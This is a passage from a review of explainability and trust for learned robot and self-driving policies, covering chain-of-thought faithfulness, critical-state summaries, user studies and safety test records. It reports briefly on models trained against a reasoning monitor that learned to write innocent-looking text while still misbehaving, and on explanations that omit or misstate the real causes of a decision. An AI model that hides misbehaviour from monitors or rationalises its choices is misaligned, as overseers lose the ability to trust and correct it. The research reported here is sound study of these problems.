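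They also give a hypothetical driving example. A car's vision system registers a cyclist but classifies it as a fixed sign, and the trace includes the claim that there are no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believe the trace will look for the wrong fault. Barez and colleagues consider chain of thought useful for communication and for monitoring models, and they do not want developers to stop using it. But they want anyone who presents it as an explanation to test it and publish the results.

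Requiring a faithful explanation may seem unfair, since people also make up reasons for what they do, as Ehsan and colleagues pointed out in defence of rationalisations. Barez and colleagues reply that in critical fields, others can check a person's reasons against documents and other evidence. Training can make a model's stated reasons differ from its actual reasoning, whether or not anyone intends it, and people do not normally receive training that does this. Researchers may also inspect a model's internal activity in ways that would be unacceptable with a person.

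Written reasoning can also be functional without being faithful, because it can improve performance even when its content doesn't matter. Barez and colleagues cite work in which adding filler, such as rows of dots, before the answer helped language models solve problems they had previously failed. The extra text gave the network more room to compute. Foutter and colleagues similarly found that further training often improved a driving model's planned path even when its written reasoning stayed the same or got worse. Conversely, a trace can be faithful but make the driving worse if the policy acts on its own mistaken description of the road.

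### A chain from the camera to the movement

Foutter and colleagues define faithfulness as a formal condition on a driving policy. Their policy receives an observation o and writes a scene description z₁, a justification z₂ and a stated manoeuvre z₃. The stated manoeuvre is a pair of labels from a fixed list, one for speed and one for steering, such as "yield" and "lane keeping". The policy then outputs a movement a, which is a path for the next six seconds.

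The following equation holds for any policy that writes these steps in order and then moves:

π(a, z | o) = π(z₁ | o) · π(z₂ | z₁, o) · π(z₃ | z₁, z₂, o) · π(a | z₁, z₂, z₃, o)

Because o appears in every factor, the policy can return to the image at each step, including the last, and ignore what it has written. In a faithful policy, each step depends only on the one before it:

π(a, z | o) = p(z₁ | o) · p(z₂ | z₁) · p(z₃ | z₂) · p(a | z₃)

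The image can now affect the movement only through the text. Foutter and colleagues call a policy mechanistically faithful if changing any step changes the action only through the later steps. For example, if the policy writes "lane keeping" and an experimenter replaces this with "turn right", the car must plan a right turn, even though the image still shows the same road.

Taken literally, this condition is too strict for any usable car to meet. The list's eight speed labels and twelve steering labels allow at most 96 combinations. "Yield" and "lane keeping" do not specify where the stop line is or how the road bends, so a car that planned its path from those labels alone could not follow a curve. A working policy has to get these details from the image. The practical question is therefore how much of the car's behaviour the text determines, for example whether it determines which manoeuvre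 the car makes.

Foutter and colleagues say that it is generally impractical to train a policy directly on interventions of this kind. They use behavioural consistency instead, which a judge can assess by reading finished traces. The judge checks whether the two items in each of five pairs agree:

- the image and the scene description
- the scene description and the justification
- the justification and the stated manoeuvre
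- the stated manoeuvre and the movement
- the justification and the movement

Each pair scores 1 if its items agree and 0 otherwise. The trace's score is the product of these five scores, so a single disagreement makes it 0. The last pair is needed because the label "speed adaptation" could fit either speeding up or slowing down, so a car could comply with the label while doing the opposite of what the justification said.

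They then prove that consistency is necessary for mechanistic faithfulness, assuming a judge who makes no mistakes. In a mechanistically faithful policy, each step comes only from the one before it, so its content can be traced to that step, and the four neighbouring pairs agree. The movement depends on the justification only through the stated manoeuvre, so the movement and the justification agree too. This means every trace scores 1. A single inconsistent trace therefore shows that a policy is not mechanistically faithful.

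The proof's weak point is the move from "comes from" to "agrees with". A policy could write "the light is red", derive "so it is safe to go" from that sentence alone, and drive on. Each step causes the next, but no sensible judge would call the trace consistent. If consistency means only that one step is traceable to another, the proof holds almost by definition. But a judge who reads a trace cannot observe where a step came from, and instead checks whether it makes sense given the previous one. For that kind of judge, the proof must also assume that the policy reasons well.

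Consistency is also not sufficient, as Foutter and colleagues acknowledge, because a policy whose movements don't depend on its text can still write text that matches them. The way they prepared their training examples shows how this might happen. They gave a language model a camera image with the car's subsequent path drawn on it, along with a chart of its speed, and asked it to justify the driving without mentioning either. The model was therefore justifying a path the car had already taken. A policy trained on these examples could learn to produce text from images and movements from images as two separate skills, and the two would usually agree because they agreed in the examples.

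### The fallen tree

In Foutter and colleagues' main illustration, a fallen tree blocks the car's lane. The policy's trace includes the observations that the next lane is clear and that a dashed line separates the two, and the car changes lanes. If the stated reasons determined the manoeuvre, removing the tree from the image would keep the car in its lane. An experimenter can also check other implications of the trace, such as that the car should not pull out when there is a lorry in the next lane. A car that changes lanes whenever the next one is empty would pull out with or without the tree, and its explanation would be a rationalisation.

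Comparing one run with the tree to one run without it may not be enough. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different answers and explanations when it gets the same input twice. If a driving policy varies in the same way, an experimenter needs many runs of each kind.

A car could pass this test every time without using its text, because removing the tree changes the image, and the image may affect the text and the movement separately. To find out whether the text affects the movement, the experimenter has to leave the tree in the image and rewrite the text to say that the lane is clear. A mechanistically faithful car would then drive at the tree. A car with a direct route from its camera to its brakes would stop, making it less faithful in this sense but safer. A designer might reasonably accept a weaker connection between text and movement to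 gain that protection.

The text can also control the movement while hiding what produced the text. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, demonstrated this with language models in a reply to Barez and colleagues. They added a hint to a question x, such as a professor's supposed opinion, to make a hinted question xₕ. The model wrote the reasoning c without the hint and cₕ with it. If p is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer, then the hint has two effects:

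direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

The indirect effect measures what happens when the model receives the original question together with the reasoning it wrote under the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, this effect differed significantly from zero for all three small models on all three question sets, even though the reasoning did not mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that leaving out the hint may make the reasoning incomplete but does not prove it unfaithful.

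For someone deciding whether to trust a robot, an omission can be as harmful as a falsehood. Suppose painted crossings cause a driving policy to write "a pedestrian may step out", and this sentence makes the car slow down. A passenger who reads it does not learn about the paint and will expect the car to slow at unmarked crossings too. Foutter and colleagues' definition allows this case because it restricts how the text leads to the movement but not which parts of the image lead to the text. Barez and colleagues exclude it by requiring the text to disclose the important causes.

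### Bad reasons, long reasons and the next action

A faithful explanation can report a bad reason. If a car truthfully explains that it slowed because of paint on the road, a sensible passenger will trust it less. Supporters can accept this, since they claim only that an explanation must be faithful to justify trust, not that every faithful explanation does. They can also reply that a supervisor needs to see bad reasons. She then knows to take over at unmarked crossings, and the developer knows to collect recordings of people crossing elsewhere. If the car had said it slowed for the pedestrian, the fault would have stayed hidden until the car failed to stop.

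Jacovi, Miller and colleagues give an example in which knowledge of a flaw makes a model more useful. A credit-scoring model is right only half the time, but an explanation reveals that it is right more often about some groups of applicants than others. This doesn't improve the model, but it gives a loan officer some idea of when to believe it. An explanation helps in this way only if the person receiving it recognises the flaw, and many flaws will be less obvious than braking because of paint.

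The consistency test can penalize faithful reports of this kind. Suppose a car mistakes a cyclist for a road sign, writes "there is a sign ahead and the lane is clear", and drives on because of that mistake. The trace accurately reports why the car drove on, but a judge who compares it with the image will mark it as inconsistent. Training the policy to satisfy the judge might correct the mistake, or it might correct only the text and leave the supervisor without a warning. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models were trained against a monitor of their reasoning and learned to write innocent-looking text while still misbehaving.

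A faithful explanation can be too detailed to use, as a printout of every number in the network would be. But Barez and colleagues allow a faithful explanation to simplify, provided that it identifies the important causes and how they relate. "I changed lanes because a tree blocked mine" could meet that standard. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) found that people were more satisfied with explanations of a self-driving car's purpose than with explanations of what would have happened under other conditions, which are closer to what the fallen-tree test checks. Satisfaction measures plausibility, however, and people readily attribute purposes to a car whether or not its controller computes anything of the sort.

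That sentence is still a local explanation, so it does not cover what the car would do about a flooded road. One faithful explanation also does not guarantee that later ones will be faithful. Barez and colleagues note that a model's text might be part of its real reasoning in some contexts and only decorative in others, and a passenger cannot detect the change by listening. Passengers have to rely on someone having tested that policy's explanations in similar situations, so their trust in the explanations depends on a test record, just as trust in the driving might.

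Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how far an explanation of one decision helps with the next. They gave 18 language models pairs of similar cases, such as two patients whose records differed in one or two details. Other models then predicted the second answer from the first, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

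(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rose from 80% to 86%, for example, the score would be 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. The models' explanations scored between 11% and 37%. Explanations helped less when they came from a different model that had given the same answer, even if that model was stronger. This supports the idea that an outside reason is weaker evidence than one from the system that made the decision. The argument from faithfulness requires outside reasons to be worthless, which this result does not show. The result also comes from language models answering questions, not from robots.

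Between 5% and 15% of the models' own explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next answer wrong. In one case, a model had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

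## The view that people should learn to predict the policy

A rider who knows that her horse shies at flapping plastic can steer round it without knowing why it shies. Supporters of this view want people to know learned policies in the same way. A supervisor needs to predict accurately what the robot will do, especially where it will fail, but she doesn't need a reason for any single action. If she can do this, her trust has resolution, meaning that it distinguishes situations the robot can handle from those it can't.

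A practical advantage of this view is that researchers can check whether an explanation worked. They ask people what the robot will do, or which of two policies is better, and compare the answers with the facts. The result is people's measured understanding, which often differs from their felt understanding, or how well they say they understand the robot.

A good test of whether people have learned to predict a robot's policy has to include situations in which the policy goes wrong. If the robot acts correctly in 95 situations out of 100, someone who always predicts the correct action will be right 95% of the time without foreseeing any of the failures.

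### Critical states

People can't check what a policy would do in every possible situation, but *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) argues that they don't need to, because in most situations the choice of action hardly matters. A car on an empty motorway can go slightly faster or slower without consequence, but a car following another has to slow down at once if the one in front brakes hard. The paper calls situations like the second one critical states, and proposes showing people how the robot acts in them before they decide whether to use it.

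They give two definitions. The first counts a state s as critical if the policy's choice of action there has little randomness:

C = { s : H(π(·|s)) < t }

H is entropy, a measure of randomness, and t is a threshold the researchers choose. A policy that picks each of four actions with equal probability has an entropy of 2 bits, while one that picks one action 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time has an entropy of about 0.24 bits.

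The second definition uses the policy's Q-values, its estimates of future reward. A state is critical if the best action's value is far above the average for all the available actions:

C = { s : maxₐ Q(s, a) − (1/|A|) Σₐ Q(s, a) > t }

Suppose the four actions have values of 10, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 2.5, so the gap between the best value and the average is 7.5, and choosing at random would be much worse than choosing the best action. If the values are 10, 9, 10 and 9, the average is 9.5 and the gap is only 0.5. With a threshold of 5, only the first state would be critical.

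The definition based on randomness doesn't suit ordinary reinforcement learning, which can produce a policy that always picks the same action in a given state. Every state would then look critical. Huang's group therefore used a method that also rewards the policy for acting randomly, so that it acts consistently only where doing so increases its overall reward. They still found the Q-values more reliable, because a policy can exploit quirks of its environment to appear more random. Neither definition is easy to apply to a VLA trained only by imitation. Such a policy has no Q-values, and its randomness may reflect how much the demonstrators varied, which may not match how much the choice of action mattered.

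In the researchers' example, a car's critical states include red lights, pedestrians on crossings and empty crossings. One person sees the car stop at an empty crossing and refuses to ride in it. Another accepts the ride, but notices that none of the examples shows a pedestrian away from a crossing, and prepares to take over if she sees one. The explanation "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I will slow down" would have hidden this weakness from her.

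### Wrong actions and missing dangers

Huang and colleagues first tested how people respond to different faults, using the video game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to return a ball. They assembled sets of critical states by hand, each with at most one fault, and recruited 72 people for six conditions:

- a correct set
- a set that left out one kind of critical state
- a set with a mild false alarm, meaning a state that isn't really critical
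- a set with a clear false alarm
- a set in which the policy took the wrong action in a critical state
- no set, only the statement that the policy wins 95% of its games

Participants then rated the policy and chose whether to take control in each of six situations. They had agreed beforehand that only two of the six were critical.

Seeing a wrong action had a large effect. These participants trusted the policy less than people who saw the correct set, were less willing to deploy it and were more inclined to think it needed their help (p < 0.0001 for each). Neither omitting a critical state nor including a false alarm significantly changed any of these ratings. People shown a set with either fault tended to take control more often in the two critical situations, but this could easily have been chance (p = 0.11). With about 12 people in each condition, the study could have missed a moderate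 effect. The researchers suggest that people gave the policy the benefit of the doubt because Pong is so simple.

Omissions are also harder to notice than wrong actions. The viewer has to think of the danger herself and then realise that it is missing from examples that all look fine. Even if she does, it may be missing only because there is room for just a few examples.

The more serious problem is that both definitions rely on the policy's own output. If a car has not learned that a pedestrian on an open road is a danger, its Q-values there may be similar for every action, and the situation will never appear among its critical states. The critical states therefore omit dangers the policy has not learned to recognise, which are the ones a supervisor most needs to know about.

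*Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reduces this dependence by defining criticality as the reward an agent can expect to lose if it takes several random actions in a row instead of following its policy. Researchers can measure that loss by trying the random actions. The paper also offers a measure that needs less computation and tends to rise with the loss. A state's safety margin is the number of random actions the agent can take before the loss is likely to exceed a set limit. In the Atari game Beamrider, the 5% of decisions with the smallest margins contained 47% of one agent's losses, so a supervisor who watched only those decisions might prevent about half of its errors. But the definition can miss dangerous states. If a car is already heading for a pedestrian, random steering can hardly make things worse, so the state would not be critical under this definition.

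### Telling a better driver from a worse one

For their main study, Huang and colleagues trained two policies to steer a simulated car past slower traffic. Policy A trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed about once in 700 time steps. Policy B trained for 3,000 iterations, crashed about once in 640 time steps, and failed in a few simple situations that A had learned to handle.

The researchers recorded 10,000 time steps of each policy and took the most critical 10%. They sorted these into ten groups of similar states and picked the most critical state from each group. A third of the 60 participants saw these states for both policies, a third saw a minute of ordinary driving by each, and a third saw each policy act in randomly chosen states. All participants then rated how likely they would be to take control in nine situations, seven of them critical.

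People who had seen the critical states were more inclined to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). The other two groups showed no significant difference. This comes close to the experiment missing from the studies of trust in robots that explain themselves, because the method of explanation stayed the same while the policy got worse, and people intended to rely on it less. They also rated the worse policy as less trustworthy, but not significantly so.

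There are two reasons for caution. Seeing critical states made people less inclined to take control from either policy, so they were more willing to rely on the bad policy as well as the good one. The researchers also counted trust as appropriate if people trusted A more than B, and tested the seven critical situations together. The result therefore shows that people could tell the policies apart, which is useful when choosing a car, but not that they knew where each policy would fail.

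### Teaching a policy by example

A display of critical states is one kind of strategy summary, also called a policy summary. Other researchers choose a summary's examples as a teacher would, based on what the learner is likely to believe. Qian and Unhelkar (2024) tried this in *Interactively Explaining Robot Policies to Humans* with a physical robot that sorted blocks from a table into two bins. It picked up tall red blocks first, then tall green, then small red, then small green.

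Their software starts from 32 hypotheses that a person might hold about the robot's priorities, and picks the examples that should most strengthen belief in the correct one. People can also set up their own situations and watch what the robot does. All 24 participants could use an animated robot, and half could also use the real one. They then answered 30 questions about its behaviour. Half of the questions concerned ordinary arrangements of blocks, and half involved things the robot's software did not allow for, such as strange objects, two objects in one place or different lighting.

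| Training | Correct in familiar situations | Correct in unfamiliar situations |
|---|---|---|
| Animated robot only | 97.2% | 75.0% |
| Animated and real robot | 100% | 81.1% |

Participants learned the ordinary behaviour well, even though they had seen fewer than one in a thousand of the possible arrangements. Practice with the real robot made no significant difference in unfamiliar situations (p = 0.20), although participants rated the real robot's importance to their learning at 6.21 out of 7. The practice may have taught them something the test didn't measure, but the rating alone can't show that.

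The robot's task was also unusually easy to summarise. Qian and Unhelkar computed the policy from a complete description of the task and its rewards instead of training a network on data, so a short list of priorities described it exactly. There may be no such list for a VLA with billions of parameters.

Even simple policies can be hard to teach when they involve close trade-offs. In the thesis *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) borrowed a method from mathematics teaching, where pupils who explain and correct a wrong answer sometimes remember the lesson better. Participants learned the policies of two simulated robots on small grids. One was a taxi that delivered a package while avoiding mud, and the other could save energy by picking up a skateboard. To predict the robots' routes, people had to work out their trade-offs, such as whether crossing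 mud was worse than taking two extra steps.

Everyone saw the same demonstrations and took the same practice tests, with corrections when they were wrong, but the test format differed among three groups. One group predicted the robot's route. Another predicted it and explained their reasoning in writing. The third saw a wrong route, usually the most common mistake from an earlier study, and had to explain the error before giving the right route and the reason for it. Thirty-nine people took a final test, and 30 of them returned about a day later for a second one.

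The data supported none of the thesis's six hypotheses. The format had no significant effect on how many routes people predicted correctly in either the immediate test (p = 0.53) or the later one (p = 0.87). The two groups that wrote explanations improved slightly between the tests while the other group got slightly worse, and Narayan thinks this suggests that the new formats help people remember a policy. But that difference was not significant either (p = 0.59), and only 8 to 12 people in each group took the second test. Narayan estimates that a proper trial would need 20 to 40 people per group.

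How well people felt they understood the robot did not differ significantly between the formats. But in pilot sessions, Narayan noticed that people often rated a test as more informative when it confirmed what they already believed. People who are wrong about the robot learn most from tests that contradict their beliefs, so a teacher who relied on these ratings might drop the most useful tests.

### Measured and felt understanding

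The format of an explanation can affect how well people predict a policy, even when the content stays the same. In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) showed 231 people a simple policy for a simulated car on a motorway. Each person saw it in one of four formats: a decision tree, a paragraph of text, simplified and indented text, or a short program. All four described the policy exactly, so they were equally faithful.

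Participants watched four short clips and predicted what the car would do next, first without the explanation and then with it. They also rated their confidence in each answer from 0.2 to 1. The researchers added this number to a person's score if the answer was correct, subtracted it if the answer was wrong, and compared the totals with and without the explanation. Someone who changed a wrong answer given with 0.6 confidence to a correct one given with 0.8 confidence would gain 1.4 points.

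People who had the tree made more correct predictions than people who had either text (p < 0.01 for the plain version and p < 0.001 for the simplified one). But people rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree (p < 0.05) or the program (p < 0.001). No format significantly affected trust, so better prediction did not bring more trust. The same was true of the text summary in the medicine-bottle study.

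The best format depended on computing experience. People with little experience did relatively better with the simplified text, while those with more did relatively better with the tree and the program. An explanation that prepares an engineer to supervise a car could therefore confuse a passenger.

Tambwekar and Gombolay also showed each person one of two videos before the test. The same policy drove the car in both, but in one the car reached a finish line and in the other it crashed. Seeing the crash worsened people's attitude to the car (p < 0.05) but had no significant effect on their prediction scores.

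The gap between how well people felt they understood a policy and how well they measurably understood it was even wider when they had to identify the policy's goal. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different goals: eating dots, hunting ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. They gave 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which goal each agent was pursuing, a question that guessing would answer correctly 25% of the time.

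| Explanation | Correct goal | Felt understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of future rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People felt that they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, but their answers based on the description were little better than guesses. Even when they were very confident in those answers, they were right only 20.8% of the time. With the video, accuracy rose with confidence, from 31.2% for unconfident answers to 60.3% for very confident ones. The forecast helped mainly with the agent whose goal was to die, because only that agent's expected rewards were negative.

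*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar gap in a larger study, though the study didn't involve a robot's policy. Its 286 participants answered multiple-choice questions about everyday situations with advice from a virtual agent, and the advice was wrong on 5 of the 14 main questions. Seven groups received different kinds of explanation, all written by the researchers, and an eighth received none. The more explainable people found the agent, the more they trusted it (ρ = 0.56), but perceived explainability correlated only weakly with correct answers (ρ = 0.15).

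In Silva and colleagues' study, accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the eight groups, including the one given no explanation, so the comparison doesn't support their conclusion that explainability improves performance. Trust and people's readiness to follow the agent's advice did not differ significantly either. People did rate explanations of what would have changed the agent's answer as more explainable than no explanation, and tables of probabilities as the least explainable of all.

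Information about current robots' performance can also make people feel better prepared than they are. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed 112 people without robotics training 16 household tasks from published evaluations of learned policies. Before watching each attempt, people received some combination of four facts: the robot's estimated chance of success, its most likely way of failing, and the same two facts about a similar task. The estimates were actually the measured results. Each fact made people feel better informed, but only the estimated chance of success significantly improved their predictions of whether the robot would succeed.

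Even with that estimate, they were right only 61.9% of the time. The robots succeeded at about 66% of attempts on average, so someone who always predicted success would have been right slightly more often. The measure is harsh, because Sheidlower and colleagues inferred predictions from confidence ratings and counted a neutral rating as a prediction of failure. It also doesn't count whether people foresaw how a robot would fail. A person who knows that the robot tends to drop the vase can stand ready to catch it, even if she can't tell whether the robot will drop it this time.

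### Judging a retrained policy

When developers retrain a policy, a supervisor's understanding of it can go out of date. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied whether people can tell if an update has improved a policy. The 280 people in their analysis watched an agent collect coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava, and corrected its moves. The software then chose, from a set of already trained policies, one that best matched the corrections. The researchers warned people that this new policy could be better or worse than the old one.

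One group simply received the update. The others watched the old and new policies side by side on the board they had just corrected, on a random board, or on the board where the two policies' scores differed most, and chose between them. This happened five times. Participants then chose whether they or the agent would play a round for a cash bonus.

The board with the largest difference helped people most when the update had made the agent worse overall. People who saw it chose the better policy in 72.7% of these cases. People who saw the board they had corrected did so in 42.0% (p = 0.0002), which means they accepted more than half of the harmful updates. They were better at judging whether the agent had improved on the corrected board, but an update can improve play on one board and harm it on most others.

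Average satisfaction with the explanations did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw the corrected board gave higher ratings for how well the demonstrations showed the effect of their feedback (5.06 against 4.55, p = 0.042). A developer who chose between the displays by asking users might therefore have picked the one that let through more harmful updates.

The better display also avoids a weakness of critical states, because Solomon and colleagues selected the board using the scores the policies achieved rather than the policies' own estimates. The display can therefore include a danger that neither policy has learned to recognise, provided that one of them happens to handle it better. However, someone must first run both policies on many boards and score the results. A developer who has done this could just publish the scores, although a demonstration also lets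 people see what the worse policy does wrong.

### Situations unlike those shown

One objection is that people learn to predict a policy from examples, so their predictions may fail in situations the examples don't cover. In the block-sorting study, predictions were less accurate in unfamiliar situations, and even those figures may overstate how well the method works. Qian and Unhelkar suggest that people may have guessed, correctly, that the robot would ignore objects it had no category for. A learned policy may behave much less predictably with an unfamiliar object.

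One reply is that people can explore the policy's limits themselves. When participants had access to the real robot, one tested it with a green packet of chewing gum and green marker pens to see whether it would mistake them for green blocks. Another put a shoe on the table. These experiments were sensible, and a sentence of explanation would not have replaced them. But they take time, and the equivalent experiment with a car and a pedestrian is dangerous outside a simulator.

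Supporters can also say that a supervisor doesn't have to predict everything, because she can take over when she recognises a situation unlike any she has seen the robot handle. This works for an obviously unfamiliar object, such as a shoe, but what is unfamiliar to a policy may not look unfamiliar to a person. A change in the lighting, for example, may look trivial to her and still disrupt the robot's vision. Huang and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty, that their method relies on users knowing the task well and generalising correctly from a few examples.

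People who insist on faithful explanations can reasonably reply that knowing what causes the car's behavior, such as the paint on a crossing, helps a supervisor predict what it will do on roads where she has never seen it drive. Examples could teach her the same thing, but only if they included an empty crossing and a pedestrian on an open road. Whoever chose those examples would have to suspect the paint already or find the failure by testing.

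## The view that trust should rest on testing

Supporters of this view trust a robot if it has performed well in tests and independent safeguards limit the harm when it fails. They don't need to know why it acts as it does. An explanation may help a developer find a fault, but on this view it gives a passenger no good reason to trust a self-driving car.

Doctors often trust a treatment because it clearly works, even when no one knows how. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that accuracy can matter more than explainability in medical AI too.

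*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) defends a more general theory, computational reliabilism, which holds that an algorithm's output is justified if the algorithm is reliable, whether or not anyone can show how it produced the output. Similarly, reliabilists hold that a person with good eyes is justified in believing there is a chair in front of her, even if she knows nothing about how vision works. *Grounds for trust* (2019) developed the theory for computer simulations, and Durán extends it to machine learning in science. In these scientific uses, a scientist can usually check a result before acting on it, whereas a robot's output is already a movement.

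Durán's condition also concerns the algorithm, not the person relying on it, so a reliable policy could meet the condition before anyone had tested the policy. Justified trust requires evidence of reliability as well. A test record can provide that evidence, because an unreliable robot would probably have produced a worse record.

Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, argue that people will sometimes have to trust without an explanation. They model an expert's knowledge as a network of N_R concepts, N_K of which the listener shares. To explain a new concept, the expert has to find a shared one and connect the new one to it, trying one concept at a time without knowing which are shared. Even if every concept is connected to every other, the expected number of attempts is:

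E(T) = N_R / (N_K + 1)

An expert who has 300 concepts and shares 10 of them with the listener would need about 27 attempts. An expert who knew twice as much but shared the same 10 would need about 55. Each attempt takes time, and each failure suggests that the two people have less in common than the expert thought. Giving up can therefore be rational, even when both people are honest and a shared concept exists. The listener must then reject the expert's conclusion or take it on trust.

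The model fits robots less well. It treats the search as a series of random draws, which a good teacher would improve on, and it concerns unfamiliar concepts. A passenger can already understand "I slowed because of the paint on the road" but would find it hard to check whether that is true. Truong and colleagues also want developers to build up verifiable records of reliability in particular areas of use, and they warn that convincing but spurious explanations may lead people to stop asking for real ones.

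### How much a test record proves

Suppose a robot completes 300 independent trials without a failure. If it succeeds in any one trial with probability R, its chance of succeeding in n trials in a row is Rⁿ. The confidence that the robot is at least that reliable is:

C = 1 − Rⁿ

Setting C to 95% and n to 300 gives an R of about 0.99, so the failure rate is at most about 1%. A robot that failed more often than that would have had less than a 5% chance of completing all 300 trials without a failure. A single failure would raise the bound to about 1.6%. Even 1% is too high for many jobs, since a robot that handled 100 glasses a day could break an average of one a day.

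A clean record should still raise the confidence of the buyer who thought a policy was 70% likely to be reliable. Suppose a reliable policy fails once in 1,000 trials on average and an unreliable one fails once in 100. The reliable policy would complete 300 trials without a failure 74% of the time, and the unreliable one 4.9% of the time. After seeing a policy do so, the buyer should think it about 97% likely to be reliable.

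Rare disasters require far more testing. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same formula to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, developers would need this many miles without a death:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R) = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million

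A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, proving it would probably take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years. Injuries are more common than deaths, so they are easier to test for. The same fleet could show that it matches the human rate of reported injuries by driving 3.9 million miles without one, which would take two months.

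Robotaxis now have a record on this scale. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. They were in about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, while human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have been in about 58. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) covers an independent study of about 50 million of Waymo's miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

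This is strong evidence that the cars injure fewer people, and it involves no explanation of any manoeuvre. It is weaker evidence about deaths. Waymo's total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure applies only if nobody dies, and Waymo's measure combines deaths with serious injuries.

The evidence was also not available before the first passengers rode. Kalra (2017) told Congress in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits* that there was no proven, practical way to establish a self-driving car's safety before widespread use, and recommended starting with pilot studies in limited settings. Waymo decides whether new software is ready by compiling a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the remaining risk is reasonable. The road record can then show whether those decisions were sound.

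### When use differs from the tests

The formula assumes that trials are independent and that the robot will meet the same mix of situations in use as in the tests. Three hundred attempts to lift the same cup from the same spot are not 300 independent trials of lifting cups. The mix matters because the failure rate in use is an average over situations:

failure rate in use = Σ q(s) f(s)

Here f(s) is the failure rate in situation s, and q(s) is how often that situation occurs in use. A test measures the same sum, but for the mix of situations the tester chose. Suppose a robot never fails at a dark table but fails half the time at a white one. Three hundred trials at a dark table will produce no failures and an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. If one home in ten has a white table, the robot's real failure rate will be 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%.

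Waymo's record has similar limits. The human figures in its comparison exclude freeways, and its cities get little snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) say the cars travel only on urban roads already mapped. The record therefore justifies more trust in the next ride across Phoenix than in a first ride over a snowy mountain pass.

### A careful test of robot arms

In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a team at Toyota Research Institute tested learned policies for a two-armed robot in 1,800 real runs and more than 47,000 simulated ones. Some policies had trained only on the task being tested, while others had first trained on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations of many tasks. The real tasks ranged from putting a kiwi fruit in the centre of a table to coring and slicing an apple.

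Each policy attempted each real task 50 times under each condition. The policies ran in random order, and the person running the trial did not know which one was in control. Before each run, that person matched the scene to a reference image so every policy started from nearly the same arrangement. Other people rechecked about 27% of a larger set of runs and found a 2.3% discrepancy in the recorded successes.

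The team then tested the policies under changed conditions. For the three simplest real tasks, they moved the policies to a different robot station, or used unfamiliar objects and added clutter. In simulation, they changed the lighting, the cameras, and the colours and textures of the objects and table top. Success rates fell on most tasks, and the benefit of broad training became much clearer than it had been under ordinary conditions. On 16 simulated tasks included in the broad training, policies given both broad and task-specific training did significantly better than single-task policies on 3 tasks under ordinary conditions and on 10 under changed conditions.

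The success rates do not predict how the robots would perform in a home. The team wanted to compare policies, so they made the tasks hard, aiming for about 50% success. They also avoided changes that would make many runs fail, since they would learn little from those about which policy was better. This makes sense for a comparison, but a buyer would want to know about those changes. Fifty trials also give little precision. Even a perfect score would show only that the failure rate was below about 6%. The team warns that many robotics papers may be measuring noise because they use too few trials.

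The tests exposed a fault that few people would have predicted. In simulation under ordinary conditions, one broadly trained policy succeeded in only 33.5% of its attempts to turn a cup upside down. The robot never left its starting position in 89 of the 200 runs, though it did not freeze this way when the conditions were changed.

Testing revealed this fault but not its cause. In a separate analysis, the Toyota team found that policies had trouble starting to move if their training recordings began with the robot standing still, which happened when the operator made a mistake or the software was slow to load. This may have contributed to the freezing, and supporters of testing value this kind of explanation because it suggests a repair. But the repair also needed testing, because removing the idle moments improved the single-task policies in simulation but made the broadly trained policy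 worse when it had no further training on a particular task.

### Safeguards and policies that software can check

A safeguard can reduce how much testing the policy itself needs. Some safeguards check a robot's reasoning as it runs, while simpler ones just limit its speed or force. Suppose a car fails to brake in 1% of emergencies, and a separate emergency brake misses 1% of those failures. The combined failure rate is 0.01%, which would take about 30,000 trials without a failure to demonstrate directly. This calculation holds only if the two systems fail independently. If fog blocks the view of both the car's camera and the brake's, the second system adds little protection.

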